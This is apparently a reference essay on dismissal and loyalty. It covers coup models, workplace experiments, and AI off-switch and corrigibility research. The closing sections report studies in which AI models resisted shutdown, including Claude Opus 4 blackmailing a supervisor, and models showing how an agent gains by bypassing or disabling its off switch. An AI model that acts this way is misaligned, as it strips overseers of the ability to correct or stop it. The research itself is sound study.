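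Let x be the strength of the general's forces, which is his ability multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own guard has a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability x/(x + 1), and the general defeats the outside threat with probability x/(x + T). Ruling is worth 1 to him, serving the ruler is worth b, and defeat is worth nothing. He therefore compares

loyalty: b × x/(x + T)

with

a coup: x/(x + 1) × x/(x + T) − c.

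Rearranging these shows that he stays loyal if

T ≥ (x/c) × [x/(x + 1) − (b + c)].

With the values McMahon and Slantchev use for their graphs (b = 0.25 and c = 0.3), a general whose forces have a strength of 4 rebels when the threat has size 1, because a coup is worth 0.34 to him and loyalty 0.20. When the threat has size 4, he stays loyal with the same forces, because loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10.

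A ruler who knows the size of an outside threat can always prevent a coup by limiting the army. In the graphed example, the general is 16 times as able as the ruler, and the best army against a threat of size 1 would have a strength of 3. Since he would use that army against her, she gives him one with a strength of about 2.2, just low enough to keep him loyal. This reduces her chance of surviving the outside threat from 75 to 69 per cent.

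She has a harder choice if only the general knows how serious the threat is. If she prepares for a small threat, he stays loyal, but the enemy may defeat them both if the threat is large. If she prepares for a large threat and it turns out to be small, he has the means and motive to overthrow her. With the figures above, she should take that risk only if she is about 96 per cent sure that the threat is large. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups result from uncertainty about the threat, not from the threat itself.

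McMahon and Slantchev's model implies that coups should be most common after a long peace, when ruler and general have the least shared evidence about their enemies. They cite Piplani and Talmadge's finding that coups are less likely in wartime, but this could also be because an army at the front has fewer opportunities to seize the capital.

The ruler in this model never dismisses anyone. Her general compares his life under her with what he would gain by ruling, without considering whether he expects to keep his post.

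### Soldiers who expect to be disbanded

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models soldiers who know that a new government will want to dismiss them. A rich elite first decides whether to build an army to keep the poorer majority from power. If it does, it sets the soldiers' pay, and they choose whether to repress the majority or attempt a coup. After a successful coup, they rule permanently and pay themselves as much as taxes allow. If repression fails, a democracy takes over that has no use for the army but cannot disband it until the following year.

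To prevent a coup in that first year, the democracy must pay each soldier at least

β/(1 − β) × γ × (m − a).

Here γ is the probability that a coup succeeds, m is a soldier's yearly income under military rule, a is his yearly income as a civilian in a democracy, and β is how much he values next year's income relative to this year's.

Suppose, with invented figures, that m is 50, a is 10, γ is 0.2 and β is 0.9. To prevent a coup, the democracy must pay each soldier 9 × 0.2 × 40, or 72. It can raise at most 50 per soldier, since a military government would already be taxing as heavily as it could, so the soldiers attempt a coup. The elite could have kept the same soldiers loyal for 16.2 a year because it would have gone on employing them, whereas the democracy has to compensate them in a single year for everything they would lose if it survived.

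Both sides could do better if the government could credibly promise the soldiers good pay for many years, because a coup disrupts the economy and may fail. But the soldiers know that the government will prefer to disband the army once it can do so safely. A democracy in this model always pays to prevent a coup if it can afford to. At a γ of 0.1, it would need to pay only 36 per soldier, and nobody would rebel.

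Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a foreign enemy can make a democracy more secure, because it gives the government a reason to keep the army, so the soldiers can believe the government's promises. McMahon and Slantchev instead argue that a plotter who seized power would have to fight the enemy himself. Acemoglu and colleagues find that natural resources make a democracy less secure, because a military government could keep the income from them.

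In the basic model, the elite either pays its army enough to prevent a coup or has no army. In an extension, the elite must set the soldiers' pay before it knows whether they will have a chance to rebel that year. It may then pay them nothing and accept the risk. A ruler who suffers a coup may therefore have known how to prevent it but decided that it cost too much.

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the problem is a government's inability to make credible promises. They argue that a government cannot disband an army overnight, so the continuing danger of a coup should give it reason to keep paying the soldiers. This argument holds only while the soldiers can still rebel. If the government can retire generals one at a time, each too weak to resist alone, its promises stop being credible before all the generals are gone, and those who remain have reason to act early.

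### Able ministers and loyal ones

A ruler who fears her minister can appoint a less capable one. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this trade-off between loyalty and competence in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, calls theirs the first such model for autocracies. In their model, an outside enemy threatens the ruler, and the minister can betray her by doing nothing to stop it. An able minister is better at judging the enemy's strength, so he knows when betrayal is likely to benefit him. A less able one is easier to keep loyal and costs less. But the ruler doesn't want a completely incompetent minister, because he would waste money defending her against enemies who are no danger.

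McMahon and Slantchev reach the opposite conclusion, that a ruler should always hire the ablest general she can find. A general who is twice as able is just as strong with half the resources, and no more dangerous. Since resources cost her money and ability does not, she does better to hire talent and keep the army small. They also object that competence in Egorov and Sonin's model does not affect the chance of defeating the enemy. If a less competent minister is more likely to lose the war, the money he saves the ruler matters much less.

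This advice depends on the principal being able to offset a general's talent by giving him fewer soldiers. A budget limits what a quartermaster can buy, but having fewer soldiers does not stop a persuasive general from winning over officers in other regiments. Able people can also cost more to hire, since they can often earn more elsewhere.

Gehlbach describes work in progress with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the minister himself may seize power, and would then need a minister of his own. In general, their ruler recruits a minister who is neither too incompetent nor too competent. A more capable ruler can appoint a more capable minister, as Kemal Atatürk could with İsmet İnönü. A weak ruler may do best with no minister at all, because he would have to give up more to keep one loyal than the minister's help was worth. A ruler may also do best without a minister when power brings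 great wealth, since any minister would be tempted to seize power.

These models make different assumptions about how a minister uses his ability. A ruler should want a less able minister if he uses his ability mainly to judge when to betray her, but the ablest she can get if he uses it mainly to defeat her enemies and she can limit what else he does with it. Real ministers use it for both. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin find that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes of losing power, and these higher stakes make her care more about loyalty than competence.

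A commander can also bring down a ruler without a coup, by declining to defend him. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime. A general who expects the next government to need him has little reason to fire on a crowd surrounding the palace. Zakharov's model in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) has a subordinate choose how loyal to be, and that choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. A ruler may therefore need to worry about a general's prospects under the next regime as much as about his ambitions.

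Some rulers can share power with their commanders instead of choosing weak ones, though this reduces their ability to dismiss those commanders. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that rebel leaders who win power often share it successfully because they and their commanders learned during the war that they could rely on each other.

### One general's decision

In an example made up for this reference, a general believes that his ruler may dismiss him, and he can attempt a coup first. A successful coup is worth 100 to him, a failed one −50, keeping his post 20, and dismissal 0. If p is the probability that the coup succeeds, its expected value is 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50.

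| Chance of success | Value of striking | Sure to keep his post (20) | Sure of dismissal (0) | Sure of dismissal with a pension (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 | stays loyal | leaves | leaves |
| 40% | 10 | stays loyal | strikes | leaves |
| 50% | 25 | strikes | strikes | strikes |

At a 40 per cent chance of success, the general's decision depends on what he expects the ruler to do. If he thinks she will dismiss him with probability d, waiting is worth 20(1 − d) to him, so he strikes only if d is more than one half. A rumour that convinces him he is about to be dismissed can therefore start a coup whether or not it is true.

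The ruler might therefore try to dismiss him without warning, before he can call out his troops. This may work once. But if she becomes known for sudden dismissals, other generals will worry even when they have heard nothing about being dismissed, and those with a 40 per cent chance of success may strike on slight evidence.

In the previous section's wage models, an agent behaves better when he has more to lose from dismissal. Here, making dismissal worse can cause a coup. Suppose the ruler imprisons the generals she removes, so that dismissal is worth −20 instead of 0. The 30 per cent general, who would have left quietly before, now prefers to strike, because striking is worth −5 to him. The ruler would be safer if she made a failed coup worse for the general and left dismissal harmless. If failure were worth −100 instead of −50, striking would be worth −20 to the 40 per cent general, and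 he would accept dismissal without a pension.

Higher pay deters only generals who expect to keep their post. If the ruler raises the value of the post from 20 to 30, a secure general with a 50 per cent chance of success no longer strikes, because striking is worth 25. If he is certain she is about to dismiss him, the raise makes no difference. A pension can deter a general who is leaving, but only if he believes she will pay it. At a 40 per cent chance of success, striking is worth 10, so he accepts dismissal with a pension of 15 only if he thinks he is more than two-thirds likely to receive it. A ruler with a record of cancelling pensions may have to deposit the money abroad.

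Dividing his command may cost the ruler less than giving him a pension. If taking away two regiments reduces his chance of success from 40 to 30 per cent, she can dismiss him without one. But she has to take the regiments away without convincing him that dismissal comes next. Historical commanders have faced much the same choice, usually with less certainty about the odds.

### Contracts that nobody can enforce

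Economic models of agency usually assume that a court will enforce whatever contract the two sides sign and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Very few include an agent more capable than the principal. These models suit a shop and its sales assistant, but not a general who can arrest the judges, and they may not suit an AI system that can act in ways its owner has never thought of.

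The prospect of repeat business can lead an agent to keep its agreements without a court to enforce them, but an AI system strong enough to defy the police might have little to gain from dealing with people. One reply is that people would stop using AI once they found that they could not enforce their agreements with it. This would protect them only if they found out before the system did serious harm and could still manage without it.

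We cannot judge from the existing models how dangerous such a system would be, because their assumptions exclude much of the danger. But a programmer can shape a machine's goals, which a ruler can hardly do with a general's. Several researchers have asked whether a machine could be given goals that lead it to leave its off switch alone.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that is supposed to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human always knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the other two options. She will allow good actions and stop bad ones, so the robot can learn from her decision whether its action is good.

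Suppose the mill's buying program is considering a large order of wheat. The order is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. If the program acts at once, the expected value is 9.5 − 1, or 8.5. If it waits for the owner to decide, and she never makes mistakes, she approves the order only if it is good, and the expected value rises to 9.5.

Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time. She approves a good order with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so waiting is worth

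0.95 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.6 − 0.2 = 7.4.

Since 7.4 is less than 8.5, a program designed only to benefit the owner will place the order without giving her a chance to stop it. It would wait if her error rate were below about 9.5 per cent.

Whether the program waits depends on its own uncertainty as well as the owner's accuracy. If it thought the order only 80 per cent likely to be good, acting would be worth 4 and waiting 5.6. With an owner who errs 20 per cent of the time, it waits if the probability that the order is good lies between a third and eight-ninths. Below that range it switches itself off, and above that range it acts without waiting for her. The program may therefore become less willing to let her interrupt as it learns more about what she wants. That is reasonable if it has learned correctly, but a program that is confidently wrong also stops waiting, and that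 is when she most needs the switch.

The philosopher Sven Neth gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer. First, it might not value learning what the human wants. In standard decision theory, free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, but a machine that treats risk differently may turn it down. Second, even a machine that values learning may not be certain that the human's decision will reveal her real preferences. Both objections apply even if engineers could build a machine with exactly the uncertainty that the game requires.

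In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Andrew Garber and colleagues, presents a version in which the machine can have private information. They find that the machine may then avoid being switched off even if it shares the goals of a perfectly rational human.

An invented example shows why a program that serves its owner's interests may still bypass her. Only the program knows whether wheat is cheap today, and only the owner knows whether her store is nearly full. On a cheap day, an order is worth 10 if she has room and 6 if she is nearly full. On an ordinary day, it is worth 5 if she has room and −20 if she is nearly full. All four cases are equally likely. If the program always waits for her decision, she cancels whenever the store is nearly full, because she cannot tell cheap days from ordinary ones and an order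 would then lose 7 on average. The expected value is 3.75. If the program orders at once on cheap days and waits only on ordinary ones, the expected value rises to 5.25.

The owner could ask the program to report the price before ordering. But Garber and colleagues find that allowing limited communication can sometimes make a machine defer less. The owner also cannot tell a program that ignores her for her own good from a faulty one.

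### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues posed a related problem in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They call a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Their machine has one set of goals for normal operation, but once somebody presses a button, its only goal is to shut down safely.

The difficulty is in balancing the agent's score for doing its job against its score for shutting down. Suppose the buying program scores 100 for a year of good purchases. If it scores 50 for shutting down after the owner presses the button, it does better by keeping her away from the button. If it scores 150, it does better by provoking her into pressing it, perhaps by buying a shipload of rotten wheat.

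Soares and colleagues examine a method that adjusts the shutdown score so that the program's expected score is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. The program then has no reason to prevent a press or to cause one. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, so it would not spend a pound to mend a loose wire. It might also set up a second program to book lorries without giving it a button, since adding one would take effort and gain the first program nothing. Soares and colleagues conclude that they have no satisfactory solution.

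An owner who dismisses a human manager can change the locks herself, but she has less control over a program that maintains the computers its off switch depends on.

### A machine with no preference about how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried another way to remove the motive for resistance. He first argued that many agents whose choices satisfy conditions that seem plausible will try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. He then proposed dropping the condition that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. His machine has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time.

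The buying program would prefer a two-month run that earns £200 to a two-month run that earns £150, but it would have no preference between either of these and a one-month run that earns £100. Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the program were indifferent between one month at £100 and two months at £200, it should prefer the shorter run if that run earned £101 instead. A program of the kind Thornley describes would still have no preference.

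Suppose an agent buys wheat for its owner, and there is an even chance that the owner will switch it off after one month. It will have earned £100 by then, or £200 if it runs for two months. For £5 it could block the off button and reduce the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent, but it would then have £95 after one month or £195 after two. Because blocking leaves the agent £5 worse off at either length, and it doesn't count a higher chance of running longer as a benefit, it leaves the button alone. It can still work hard at buying wheat, because earning more is better at every length.

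Thornley and colleagues have also proposed a way to train such a machine. The machine earns less reward if it repeatedly chooses to run for the same length of time, which encourages it to vary the length while still doing its work well.

An important gap in the proposal is that the program won't pay to run longer, but it may still block the off switch for another reason. If moving to a cheaper computer saved £5 and happened to disconnect the switch, the program would be £5 better off however long it ran, so it would move. The owner would still need to forbid such moves or make sure they were never profitable. Engineers also have to find out whether training has produced these preferences, and a program that behaves well in small tests may behave differently when it has more to gain. Even so, a program that won't give up anything to stay on is much less dangerous than one that will.

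### Rights for machines that might strike first

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, doubt that AI developers will reliably produce systems that share human goals. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* considers advanced AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. The law lets people switch off, delete or retrain such a system whenever they like, so the system has a reason to disable them first. People who expect this have a reason to act even sooner.

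Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between a principal and an agent that can resist dismissal as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 50 to each side, and a war that both start is worth 20 to each. If only one side attacks, it gets 70 and the other gets 0. Attacking then yields 70 instead of 50 against a peaceful opponent and 20 instead of 0 against an attacker, so both sides attack and end up with 20.

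Their remedy is to give AI systems some of the legal rights that companies already have, namely to make contracts, own property and sue when wronged. They think a right not to be harmed needlessly would have little effect on its own. With contracts and property, people and AI systems could trade in small amounts over a long period, and each side would lose future profits if it destroyed the other. If continued trade were worth a further 100 to each side, peace would be worth 150, compared with 70 for a surprise attack.

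Trade gives both sides a good reason to keep the peace if each trusts the other to do so, but it cannot create that trust by itself. A side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 20 instead of 0.

Property may also make the AI system stronger. In the coup example, a pension of 15 persuades the general with a 40 per cent chance of success to leave. If he could raise that chance to 50 per cent by spending the pension on soldiers, striking would be worth 25 and he would no longer accept dismissal. An AI system that earned enough to buy its own computers would be in a similar position. Limiting what it could own might help, but would also reduce the gains from trade that were supposed to keep it peaceful.

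The promise of rights also has to be believable. People would control the courts and the legislature, at least at first, and might cancel the rights if AI systems became rich or unpopular. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, soldiers rebel because they expect the government to stop paying them once it can. McMahon and Slantchev reply that the danger of a coup makes the government keep its promises. This is not reassuring here, because AI systems' rights would then be secure only while the systems could fight for them. Later, AI systems might stop needing anything that people could sell. The gains from trade would then disappear, and with them the systems' reason for keeping the peace.

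Legal rights also have a drawback if the machine is merely defective. People could keep the power to switch off an AI system and pay it damages, as they would a human agent dismissed in breach of contract. But a deleted system has no use for money, so the damages would have to go to a copy or to some cause it cared about. If the law instead forbade owners to switch the system off, they would have no way to stop one that kept ordering wheat by mistake. Until there is better evidence that AI systems have lasting goals of their own, and that a promise would influence them, that risk is a strong reason for people to keep the power to switch them off.

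## Experiments and field data on the fear of dismissal

People usually produce more, or at least miss fewer days, when their employer can dismiss them. Researchers have found this among students in a laboratory, new bank staff and schoolteachers, and they have found a similar pattern among elected mayors. The size of the effect varies considerably, and some of the extra effort goes into looking busy.

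### Adding up numbers for a boss

Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti (2015), in *Firing Threats*, divided 170 students at an American university into groups of one boss and nine employees. They worked at computers for five periods of 20 minutes. Employees could spend the time adding up tables of 36 numbers without pen or calculator, browsing the web, or messaging each other. The boss could watch what anyone was doing, and when the boss did, a picture of an eye appeared on that person's screen.

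Every employee received a fixed $2 a period. In five groups, the boss kept the 40 cents that each correct table was worth. In six groups, the boss also kept this money but could dismiss one employee at the end of the second, third and fourth periods. In the other six, employees kept the 40 cents and the boss could not dismiss anyone. The results for the first four periods were as follows.

| Average per employee | Fixed wage | Threat of dismissal | Paid by the table |
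|---|---|---|---|
| Tables completed | 6.6 | 12.8 | 18.3 |
| Time on the web | 31.8% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Time with the work on screen | 47.5% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Tables per ten minutes of work | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The threat nearly doubled output, although the boss could dismiss at most three of the nine employees. It raised the output of both strong and weak adders. Part of the difference arose because dismissing the least productive employees raises the average output of those who remain. But output was still higher under the threat when Corgnet and colleagues also left the weakest employees out of the other groups' figures.

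Employees who feared dismissal kept the work on their screens for about as long as those paid for each table they completed, but they completed 30 per cent fewer tables. Corgnet and colleagues attribute this to impression management, which means trying to control how others see you. A simpler explanation is that people concentrate less when the next table earns them nothing. Employees on a fixed wage worked at about the same pace as those who feared dismissal. However, people got faster with practice, and once Corgnet and colleagues adjusted for time spent working, the employees who feared dismissal were slower than those on a fixed wage.

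The messages are better evidence of impression management. Employees under threat of dismissal left the boss out of 55 per cent of the messages they sent, compared with 7 per cent on a fixed wage and 9 per cent when paid by the table. Boredom would not explain why they hid their conversations.

Bosses who could dismiss people also spent more time watching them, about 12 per cent of the session compared with 2.5 per cent where employees earned money for each table. Watching was of some use, because when several employees tied for the lowest output, the boss dismissed the one caught browsing most often.

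In the fifth period the boss could no longer dismiss anyone. Average output fell from 4.7 tables to 3.5, and the share of time spent on the web rose to 21 per cent. Employees on a fixed wage throughout completed 2.1 tables in that period. Corgnet and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 3.5 and 2.1. But a software fault had ended one fixed-wage session after four periods, and with only ten groups left their test could easily have missed a real difference.

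The main weakness of the experiment is how little it resembles a job. The students worked for under two hours and knew when the boss was watching, and the boss received an exact count of their output. Brandts, Corgnet and colleagues (2018), in *A ‘threat’ is a ‘Threat’*, examined bosses with much less information about each worker. In related experiments, Brandts, Corgnet and colleagues (2021) found that even light and unobtrusive supervision can produce large incentive effects. But workers whose boss sees only how long they spend at their desks have a reason to stay there even when they are not working.

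### Bonuses in place of the threat

Falk, Huffman and MacLeod, in *Institutions and Contract Enforcement*, created a laboratory labour market and added barriers to dismissal. They built on an earlier experiment in which firms and workers signed one-period contracts. Each contract fixed the wage and stated how much effort the firm wanted, but nobody could enforce the effort. A firm could dismiss a worker by hiring somebody else for the next period.

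The barriers to dismissal took effect if a firm kept a worker beyond a probation period. Workers put in a lot of effort during probation and much less afterwards. Firms responded by avoiding long relationships and hiring more often for a single period.

Falk and colleagues found that when firms could pay only fixed wages, barriers to dismissal reduced efficiency, although firms and workers adapted by agreeing on pay that rose over time. Letting firms also pay bonuses completely offset the harm. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers called the offset almost complete. They also found that firms that could pay bonuses relied less on long relationships.

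Corgnet and colleagues note that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of fearing dismissal, because a relationship could end when the worker left as well as when the firm replaced him. The result is still encouraging for a principal who cannot easily dismiss her agent. She can offer him a reward instead, provided that she can judge his work and he wants the money.

### Bank staff after their twelfth week

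Ichino and Riphahn (2004), in *Absenteeism and employment protection*, followed 858 people hired by a large Italian bank between January 1993 and February 1995. For the first 12 weeks, the bank could dismiss them at will. After that, if a judge found a dismissal unjustified, the bank had to take the employee back and pay the wages lost during the case, which typically lasted at least a year.

The new staff missed 0.68 per cent of their working time through illness during probation and 1.50 per cent afterwards. In a 240-day working year, that would be an increase from fewer than two days to nearly four. The increase remained after Ichino and Riphahn allowed for the season, the employee's background and the branch.

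Absence jumped when protection began, and the increase was particularly clear among men, according to Ichino and Riphahn's *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*. New staff might also take more time off as they learn what their colleagues do, or as they worry less about making a good impression, but Ichino and Riphahn argue that either process would raise absence gradually rather than suddenly.

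Each of the 858 employees appears in the data for all 52 weeks of the first year, so the sample contains nobody whom the bank dismissed during probation. The rise in absence therefore can't be explained by the bank removing some employees, because the same people stayed at home more once they were safe from dismissal.

The bank study has no comparison group whose protection began at a different time, so anything else that changed for every new employee after three months could have had the same effect. Ichino and Riphahn also warn that a permanent threat of dismissal might reduce absence less, because it is easier to avoid absences for three months than for a whole career. Lower absence may not mean better work, since employees who come in ill can infect their colleagues.

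They found a similar pattern in a German survey of 6,737 full-time employees. Public employees aged at least 40 with at least 15 years' service, who were almost impossible to dismiss, missed 16.1 days a year through illness, while other public employees missed 10.3. Differences in age, health, education and type of job account for about a third of the gap. This comparison is weaker than the bank's because it involves different people.

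The no-shirking condition implies that a worker has more to fear from dismissal when jobs are scarce. Corgnet and colleagues cite research by Lazear, Shaw and Stanton on a large American company whose employees became more productive during the 2008 recession. A stronger fear of dismissal may explain this, though a recession also changes many other things about a company.

### Chicago's new teachers

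In 2004 Chicago's public schools and teachers' union agreed that head teachers could dismiss teachers with fewer than five years' experience for any reason and without a hearing. Jacob (2013), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort*, estimates that the change reduced annual absences by about 10 per cent and the share of teachers who were frequently absent by 25 per cent.

Most of the reduction came from a change in who was teaching in the district. Jacob found only modest evidence that young teachers without permanent posts changed their own behaviour. The power to dismiss therefore helped mainly by changing the staff, and less as a threat.

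Absence is also an incomplete measure of teaching. Corgnet and colleagues suggest that some Chicago teachers may have come to school more often to impress the head without working harder once there. They note that absence fell most among teachers who had been away most, whose absences a head was most likely to notice. This fits their explanation, but the same pattern would appear if heads had dismissed those teachers or persuaded them to leave.

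### Washington's teachers near the pass mark

Washington, DC, introduced a stricter system, called IMPACT, in the 2009–10 school year. Each teacher received a score from 100 to 400, and the district dismissed those who scored below 175. Teachers who scored from 175 to 249 had one year to reach 250 or lose their jobs. The district dismissed hundreds of teachers under these rules in the first three years, so the threat was credible.

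Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, used a regression discontinuity design to compare teachers who scored just below 250 with those who scored just above it. A teacher who scores 249 is probably much like one who scores 251, but only the first faces dismissal. Their main sample contained 4,178 yearly teacher records. They excluded teachers already due to be dismissed for a second low score, so that departures would reflect the teachers' own choices.

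The threat of dismissal raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Among the teachers who stayed, scores rose by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely teachers' scores are spread).

The teachers who left may have been those who expected to fail again, which would raise the average of those who remained even if nobody taught any better. In an invented example, 80 of 100 teachers would have stayed without the threat, but only 69 stay with it. If the 11 who leave would have scored one standard deviation below the average of the 80, their departure alone raises the average of the rest by 11/69, or 0.16 standard deviations. To produce the whole 0.27, they would have had to score about 1.7 standard deviations below it. That is a large gap for teachers who had all just scored about the same, so at least some of those who stayed probably did improve.

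It is harder to tell whether they taught better or only earned better scores. For most teachers, three-quarters of the score came from five classroom visits. A head teacher or deputy made three of them and might have been generous to a threatened teacher he wanted to keep, but outside experts made the other two. The schools announced only one visit in advance, so a teacher could not simply prepare five good lessons. Teachers below 250 also missed their usual yearly pay rise, so the comparison combines the fear of dismissal with the loss of money.

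Evaluation alone may improve teachers' work. Dee and Wyckoff cite a study in Cincinnati in which pupils learned more from teachers who had been through a rigorous evaluation with few formal consequences. That effect does not explain the Washington result, because the district evaluated teachers on both sides of the pass mark.

The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, gave the working paper a poor rating (WWC 2014). The paper did not give enough information for the reviewers to tell whether the teachers above and below the line were alike at the start, or whether the loss of some from the data had distorted the results. The reviewers did not find that the results were wrong. Dee and Wyckoff published the study in a journal in 2015, and Dee, James and Wyckoff (2021) returned to the subject after the district had redesigned the system. They cite work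 by Adnot and colleagues which found that aspects of the original system also raised pupils' achievement, a result that head teachers could not have produced just by marking lessons too generously.

Rewards had a similar effect on Washington's best teachers. Teachers who scored 350 earned a bonus of up to $25,000, and those who did so again the next year earned a permanent rise of up to $27,000 a year. Teachers just above 350, who were now eligible for the permanent rise if they reached 350 again, improved by 0.24 standard deviations compared with those just below. Smaller schemes have often failed. In Nashville, mathematics teachers who could earn up to $15,000 did not detectably improve their pupils' results.

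The way an employer presents a reward may matter as well as its size. In one experiment near Chicago, bonuses raised pupils' results only when the organisers framed them as something the teachers could lose. Dee and Wyckoff point out that a threat of dismissal also gives teachers something to lose. Dismissal isn't necessarily a cheap substitute for pay, though, because a school that threatens its weaker teachers must also replace those who leave.

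### Mayors who cannot stand again

Voters can dismiss a mayor by electing someone else, but they cannot use that threat against a mayor who is barred from running again. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, studied this in Brazil, where mayors may serve only two consecutive terms. They used federal auditors' reports on how towns had spent money from the central government. The government chose the towns by lottery, so mayors could not escape an audit by avoiding attention.

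First-term mayors misused less of the money than second-term mayors. A first-term mayor risks losing both his salary and the chance to steal later, while a second-term mayor has less to lose, like a mill manager who retires at the end of the month.

Second-term mayors also differ from first-term mayors in other ways, which weakens the comparison. They have won two elections and have had longer to learn how to hide a theft. Ferraz and Finan partly deal with this by comparing second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and so were about as good at winning elections, and with first-term mayors who already had political experience. However, the audits cover only federal money and can miss well-hidden theft.

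### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Companies rarely say that they have fired a chief executive, so researchers usually decide from announcements and press reports whether a departure was forced. By this count, boards force out very few chief executives in any year.

In Lucian Taylor's model in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, a board gradually learns how able its chief executive is from the company's profits, and dismisses him when it expects to gain more from a successor than the change will cost. To match the small number of recorded dismissals, Taylor has to assume that boards act as if this cost were very large. He attributes most of it to the chief executive's entrenchment and only a small part to actual losses for shareholders.

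*Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, by Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen, estimates how many departing chief executives would have stayed if their companies had done well, ignoring the official reasons for leaving. It finds that poor performance accounts for a large share of all departures, far more than researchers had classified as forced.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 companies do well in a year and 1,000 do badly. Sixty chief executives leave the successful companies, mostly to retire, and 130 leave the unsuccessful ones. Press reports describe 30 of the 130 as dismissals. A researcher who relies on the reports counts 30, while one who compares the two groups counts the 70 extra departures that would not have happened if the unsuccessful companies had done as well as the rest. Boards can therefore seem timid by the first count and fairly strict by the second.

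Taylor's estimate depends on the lower count. If many "retirements" are really dismissals, directors are less reluctant than he assumes, and he needs a smaller cost to explain their behaviour. But Jenter and Lewellen's method probably includes some people who left voluntarily. A chief executive may resign because he is tired of angry shareholders, and one whose company is thriving may delay retirement because he enjoys the job.

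Jenter and Lewellen also find that boards seem to learn slowly about a chief executive's ability. Boards may therefore force out chief executives more often than the records suggest, but later than shareholders would like. A quiet retirement helps a board that wants to replace a chief executive, since he is less likely to fight it and the company avoids a public quarrel. But it is less useful as a warning to other managers if they believe he left by choice.

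Both studies examine how boards respond to poor results. Those responses affect how seriously a chief executive should take the threat of dismissal, but he may misjudge his own board. Neither study measures whether fear of dismissal makes chief executives work harder.

### Employees whom the boss could do without

Almost everyone in the laboratory and workplace studies was easy to replace. The Italian bank had nearly 18,000 employees and could have managed without any one new clerk. The Washington school district had thousands of other teachers and had already shown that it would dismiss the weakest.

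In Corgnet and colleagues' experiment, a boss could gain by dismissing an employee without replacing him. The employees who kept their jobs completed an average of 3.2 to 3.5 tables a period, worth up to $1.40 to the boss, who would have saved a $2 wage by dismissing one of them. The cost of dismissing even an average employee was therefore negative. Bosses still used only 14 of their 18 opportunities to dismiss someone.

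A dismissed student could not do any damage either, because the software immediately cut off his access to the work and to the other employees' messages. These experiments give good reason to expect that a threat of dismissal will influence a clerk whom the employer can replace and lock out of the building. They provide much less evidence about a general with his own troops, or about a chief executive whose staff might leave with him, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do when the board dismissed Sam Altman.

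Chief executives are the hardest people in these studies to replace, and the evidence on them is the least clear. A board may keep a poorly performing chief executive because directors are protecting a friend or because they reasonably fear what the company would lose without him, and researchers cannot tell which from the number of dismissals.

One student in the laboratory did try to make the boss feel dependent on the employees. After complaining about the boss in the chat room, the student suggested a strike and added that "if C [the boss] fires all of us; C makes no income either". A strike by all nine employees would have cost the boss money, but this student was one of the two least productive people in the group. The boss had caught both of them browsing the web, and dismissed the one who had proposed the strike.

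## Tests of AI models that face shutdown or replacement

Researchers have tested AI models by telling them, partway through a job, that somebody is about to shut down or replace them. Several leading models of 2025 often resisted. Most stopped resisting when the instructions clearly put shutdown ahead of the job. Newer models do better in some of these tests, but they are also more likely to recognise that they are being tested.

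### An assistant that learns a secret

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative while working as an agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the study's best-known scenario. Claude 4 could infer from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

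Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs in tests where it faced shutdown or replacement. Models from other developers also took harmful actions in such tests. Some models used blackmail even when they faced only the threat of replacement and their goals did not conflict with the company's. Explicit warnings against harmful behaviour did not eliminate it.

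In the runs without a goal conflict, the replacement would have pursued the same goal, so the model did not need to stay on to protect it. These runs are therefore the study's best evidence for a tendency to self-preservation. But language models learn by predicting text, including thrillers, and the model may have been following a familiar plot in which a character facing a deadline learns a guilty secret and uses it. Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that Anthropic itself blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving".

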